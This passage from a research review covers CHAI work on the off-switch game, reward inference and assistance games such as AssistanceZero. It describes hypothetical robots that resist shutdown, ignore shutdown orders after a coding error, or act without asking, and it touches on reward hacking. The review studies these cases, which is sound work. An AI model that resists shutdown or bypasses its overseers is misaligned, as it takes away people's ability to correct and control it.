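In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. The LessWrong entry *updated deference* develops this into the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine that is unsure of its goal may benefit from letting better-informed people stop it, but it may benefit more from avoiding shutdown, learning all it can from watching people, and then acting alone on what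 it has learned. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. In the example above, a robot that could discover the sign of *U* by observation would get 6 without the human's permission, but only 5 by waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time.

Resistance does little harm if the machine ends up with the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the case where it doesn't with a machine that considers only whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and so could never learn from their protests that they want none of these.

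Russell replied in the same post that such a machine would need starting assumptions that gave every other goal a probability of zero. He thought this had little to do with the off-switch problem, except that it showed again that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off. He saw no problem with the machine continuing to watch if watching was certain to be harmless, but he said it should still ask if its plan carried any risk. He added that a slightly wrong goal that gave people 99.9% of what they wanted would probably serve them much better than their own unaided efforts.

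Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered that a machine stops asking well before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write to produce values far from human ones. He added that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that did the right thing but that people could not correct.

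Russell is right that the argument doesn't refute the theorem. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine has learned the wrong goal, and the theorem offers little protection there. The dispute is about whether anyone can write starting assumptions broad enough to include something close to people's true preferences, and neither man offered evidence on that.

Hadfield-Menell answered the same worry differently in the AXRP interview. He said people's preferences may drift, so their behaviour can go on providing information. If a machine had set up its inference correctly and had removed the uncertainty, he argued, it wouldn't need an off switch. He also thought that designing systems to end up behaving as fully rational agents was "probably a mistake". He concedes a good deal here, since the robot in the theorem is that sort of agent. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not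 Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning at all.

### Errors in the robot's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error could defeat the incentive. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the robot's code has the sign wrong and computes 2 + 52*θ*, and the robot does not account for this possibility. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action and ignores any order to shut down, even if it knows *θ* perfectly. The fault coincides with *θ* = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

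Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human could now order the safe action and shut down a robot that disobeyed, which gave an average of 0.9. This failed once the faulty robot could avoid the place where the switch operated. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down also failed, because a working robot then shut down as well. Carey, whose research MIRI supported, concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough for people to verify and should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

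Hadfield-Menell's later work supports much of this criticism. He and Smitha Milli studied a repeated version of the game in which a human recommends one of ten actions in each round. A robot that weighed the human's orders against its own estimates did better than an obedient one if it knew all the features that mattered. Including irrelevant features did no lasting damage. If important features were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong and might even disobey in the first round. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that designers who doubt their list of features should want the robot to defer in general, at least for a long initial period.

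Other assumptions also matter. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, considered a game of 100 rounds in which the robot does better to stay on and propose something else after the human rejects its first proposal and tells it to shut down. They restored deference by letting the human say "wait" as well as "off". They also dropped the assumption that asking has no downside. A household robot that sought permission before touching each mug would be useless, so the best policy sometimes acts without asking. Most of their disobedient robots paused or sought more information and were unlikely to carry out the rejected plan, which is much less alarming than what Carey's faulty robot does.

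### Knowing something the human doesn't

A robot with no errors in its model can still have reason to bypass the off switch, even when playing with a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper that Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

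| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person can't tell which type of code it has. The person's best response is to block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

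The robot still defers if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the human all of it. Partial improvements in either can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the robot's best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Bypassing the human helps the human in these examples because the robot is assumed to have the correct reward function. A robot with the wrong reward function could use the same private information to do harm.

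Two later proposals try to secure shutdown by design, whereas the off-switch game tried to derive it from the robot's uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks separate objectives in strict order, including deference, access to the switch, truthfulness and the task itself, and proves that this produces corrigible behaviour in the partially observable game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs.

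## Inferring preferences from imperfect evidence

The off-switch results assume that a robot already has sensible beliefs about what people might want. In later papers, Abbeel and other CHAI researchers studied how a robot could form those beliefs. One principle of the centre's approach, according to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), is that human behaviour is evidence of human preferences. Demonstrations are the obvious behaviour to use, but people also provide evidence when they write a faulty reward function or keep a room tidy.

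### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, argues that a robot should treat the written reward, or proxy reward, as evidence about the reward its designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and penalizes it for crossing grass, but it has no penalty for lava because she never thought about it. When the robot later meets lava on the shortest route, it drives in.

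The robot has to interpret that evidence in context. Alice chose her function because it worked in the places she had in mind, none of which contained lava. The robot can therefore learn a good deal from her choice about how she values grass, but nothing about how she values lava. Similarly, we can't learn how a driver values pedestrians by watching the driver on a highway that has none.

Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, *w* the weights she intended and *M̃* the training world she had in mind. A robot that pursued *w̃* in that world would accumulate certain expected feature totals, *φ̃*. The likelihood of Alice's choice is

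*P*(*w̃* | *w*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(*β* *w* · *φ̃*)

In words, she is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training world scores well by her true standards. The number *β* measures her skill. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

*P*(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(*β* *w* · *φ̃*) *P*(*w*) / *Z̃*(*w*)

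*P*(*w*) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy. *Z̃*(*w*) sums the exponential term over every proxy Alice could have written, which stops the robot from favouring a *w* merely because all behaviour scores well under it. No proxy leads the robot to lava in the training world, so every weight on lava stays as probable as it was at the start.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. In this made-up example, each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot considers three equally likely weights for a step on lava.

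| Weight on lava | Straight route (6 steps, 2 on lava) | Detour (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | +14 | −10 |

On average the straight route scores −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises expected reward still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub> from the robot's beliefs and chose the path *ξ* with the best worst case:

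*ξ*\* = argmax<sub>*ξ*</sub> min<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · *φ*(*ξ*)

This robot takes the detour, because −10 is better than −26. Taking the worst case separately at each step was safer in preliminary tests. A single sampled *w*<sub>*i*</sub> then had to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain, whereas the formula above needs one that assigns low rewards to all of them at once. The researchers also had to choose a zero point for the rewards, since worst-case planning can favour an action just because its features are zero. Measuring rewards against the average features from training worked best.

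### Tests in Lavaland

The test maps were grids of dirt, grass and targets, with lava on 5% of the squares. The training maps had no lava. In the simplest test, the robot had a feature for lava but no evidence that the weight on it was right. Another test modelled reward hacking, in which a machine earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot went to targets that both sensors identified as targets.

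In the harder tests, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The simulated designer valued a target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, then fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the proxy literally. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label the terrain and assigned rewards to its labels, partly because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as a target.

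The experiments involved no human designers, and the simulated designer made only simple, unbiased errors. Calculating *Z̃*(*w*) exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the robot must solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a shortcut based on the feature expectations in Abbeel's 2004 work. The robot works out the feature totals its behavior would produce in training under the proxy, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen *β* expert demonstrations with those totals.

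Caution can also reduce the robot's reward. If the strange ground in the example had really been worth +10 a step, the robot would still have taken the detour and lost 24 points. The researchers expected that a robot would need to ask the designer further questions. Their method also fails if none of the robot's candidate rewards is close to the true one, the same weakness that Yudkowsky and Russell argued over.

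Two follow-up papers loosened the requirements. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combined them into one estimate, so the designer didn't have to find a single function that worked in all of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allowed any set of candidate rewards for which Bayesian inference is feasible.

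### An unbroken vase

A robot can learn something about a household before anyone gives it an instruction. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, again including Abbeel and Dragan, turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

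Suppose, for example, that half of the equally short routes across the room would knock the vase over. If Alice doesn't care about vases, the chance that it survives is 1/2 after one crossing and 1/32 after five. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. A robot that starts with even odds should put the probability that she cares at 2/3 after seeing the vase survive one crossing and about 97% after five.

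The algorithm does this for whole histories. It assumes that Alice usually chooses good actions and makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. For a set of reward weights *θ*, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories *τ* that could have ended in the observed state *s*<sub>0</sub>:

*p*(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*) = Σ<sub>*τ*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *θ*)

It then adjusts *θ* to make the observed state as probable as possible, starting from a mild assumption that the weights are small. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the one in the robot's instructions, and a number *λ* sets the balance between them.

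Shah and colleagues compared this with following the instructions literally and with two ways of discouraging side effects. One penalised any change in the features of the starting state. The other penalised actions that made other states unreachable, such as breaking something that can't be repaired.

| Test | Literal | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
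| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples in a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train batteries, full instructions | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Train batteries, partial instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

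The robot that penalised change broke the toy train at once to keep it in the same place. In the apple test the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples and went on picking them. In the battery test it saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that using up batteries was acceptable. The researchers built these small worlds to show the method's properties, so the table is better evidence of how the methods differ than of how often each would work in a real house.

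In the last row, Alice had no reason to go near the far-away vase, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the vase being intact, and broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered histories in which her shortest path ran through the vase and concluded that she had avoided it.

The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes one or two steps, almost any goal could explain her actions. If it assumes far too many, it still learns what to avoid but not which tasks she wanted done, since someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much. When the method failed here, the robot did roughly what it would have done with its instructions alone.

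Robin Chauhan, the host of the TalkRL episode *DeepMind Research Scientist Dr. Rohin Shah on Value Alignment*, raised the more basic objection that the world also contains hunger and traffic accidents. Shah replied that a robot able to see the whole world would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food. It might conclude that Western countries care a little about feeding people elsewhere. Shah thought this was perhaps the wrong lesson but an accurate description of how those countries act. The method therefore learns the priorities people act on, including ones they might be ashamed of. It misses preferences that people satisfy without effort, such as having oxygen to breathe.

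The 2019 algorithm needed hand-written features and a full description of how the world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with neural networks that ran human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single state of an expert performing it. Abbeel and Dragan were again co-authors.

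### Cooking with people

All of these inferences depend on a model of how people act. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah, Abbeel and colleagues tested how much a better model helps when the goal is already known. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for 20 points. One cook's mistake hurts both players, whereas in a competitive game it would help the opponent.

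Some agents trained only with other AI agents, either copies of themselves or a varied population. Another trained with a model that imitated human players. For each kitchen, the researchers split about 16 recorded games between training this model and training a second one, which stood in for the human in simulated tests. The agents trained with other AIs scored very well among themselves but much worse with the simulated human.

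Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-trained agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained one (*p* < 0.01).

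The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the inflexible agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, those agents kept walking in one direction and colliding with the human until the human gave way. The human model was also poor in the two hardest kitchens. Carroll and colleagues could not fully rule out that the advantage came from training with an erratic partner, which exposed the agent to more situations, though the population-trained agent should have benefited somewhat from this too.

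Other researchers have continued to use the game. In a study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reported that one of four agents, CoMeDi, beat the average score with an expert human partner in the ring kitchen (*p* = 0.045). In *CooT* (2025), each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

### Learning while helping

The methods for learning from written rewards and unbroken vases first estimate what people want and then act on the estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Abbeel, Dragan, Russell and six others, argues for doing both at once, as in an assistance game. On TalkRL, Shah illustrated the argument with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her. A robot that had to settle the goal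 before acting would have to guess, but one that can learn later can make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, and ask about the filling when she gets home.

Combining learning and action also helps the robot choose which questions to ask. A household robot trying to learn Alice's complete reward function might ask where she would hide from Martians. One that plans as it learns can wait to ask that until Martians are likely to land. It can also learn from what Alice does and help within the same task, for example by fetching a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients.

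The two approaches are equivalent if all communication happens before any action, so the benefits come from letting communication and action overlap. Shah pointed out that the argument is about optimal agents and doesn't explain how to build one. This is a large gap for today's systems, because a neural network trained to score well won't necessarily track its uncertainty or plan to ask questions.

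Abbeel and Dragan also co-wrote *AvE* (2020), which avoids inferring goals. Its agent earns extra reward for increasing a person's "empowerment", or ability to control what happens around them. This is attractive when the list of possible goals is long or unknown. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also favors avoiding inference, arguing that even a slightly wrong reward function can make an assistant harmful. It extends empowerment over many time steps, while earlier methods covered only one.

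Abbeel was also one of the organisers who proposed *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021). Entrants could use any kind of human feedback to train agents for Minecraft tasks that had no reward function, such as making a waterfall and photographing it.

### Solving larger assistance games

The main practical obstacle to assistance games was the amount of computation they required. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that amount. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan were co-authors, but Abbeel was not.

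In their example, a human and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. At each step, each adds one ingredient or nothing, so each has four options. The coordinator in the 2016 solution has to choose a robot action and a rule that gives the human's action for each recipe. This makes 4² × 4 = 64 combinations with two recipes and more than four million with ten.

Malik and colleagues noticed that most of these rules are unnecessary. During planning, the algorithm has access to the robot's response to each human action, and the human knows the recipe. The algorithm can therefore calculate the human's best action directly and discard the rest, leaving four options per step however many recipes there are. They proved that this still finds the best solution. The method also works with an imperfect human, as long as the human's choices depend on how valuable each action is. It made computing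 exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster, and in the larger games the human still chose actions that taught the robot.

Even so, assistance games stayed small until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved them to Minecraft. Russell and Dragan again co-wrote the paper, without Abbeel. The assistant helps a human build a house from a plan that only the human can see, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. The game has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

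An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which raised its share of the building to just 3.5%. They warned that this change could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting.

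Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess, and picks the action that leads to the best outcomes. During training, the network learns from the results of these simulations and from the houses' true plans.

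The simulated human also had to be realistic. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people, and models that only imitated people built too slowly, so the team combined imitation with planning, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. They compared their assistant with one that predicted the human's next action, like autocomplete, and another that they had also fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper.

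| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on expert help | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These results come from tests with the simulated human. In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert, Micah Carroll, who had led the Overcooked study. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like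 them.

This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but it doesn't show that the approach beats reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. They left that method out of the comparison because people would struggle to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. The training also relied on the correct plan for every house, and nobody has such a plan for human values.

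For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the hidden goals. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect this to reduce deception, because fooling the user would no longer earn a reward. That reasoning holds only if the assistant can't fool the judge.

Work in 2026 has returned to theory. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study repeated games between a human and an assistant in which only the human can see the relevant facts. They define "assistance regret" as the difference between the pair's reward and the reward of the best joint strategy in hindsight, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting.

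What a robot should learn from a person's action depends on what that person would have done with every other goal, and people may act differently once they know what the robot believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* addresses this difficulty, which AssistanceZero avoids by training against a fixed model of the human.
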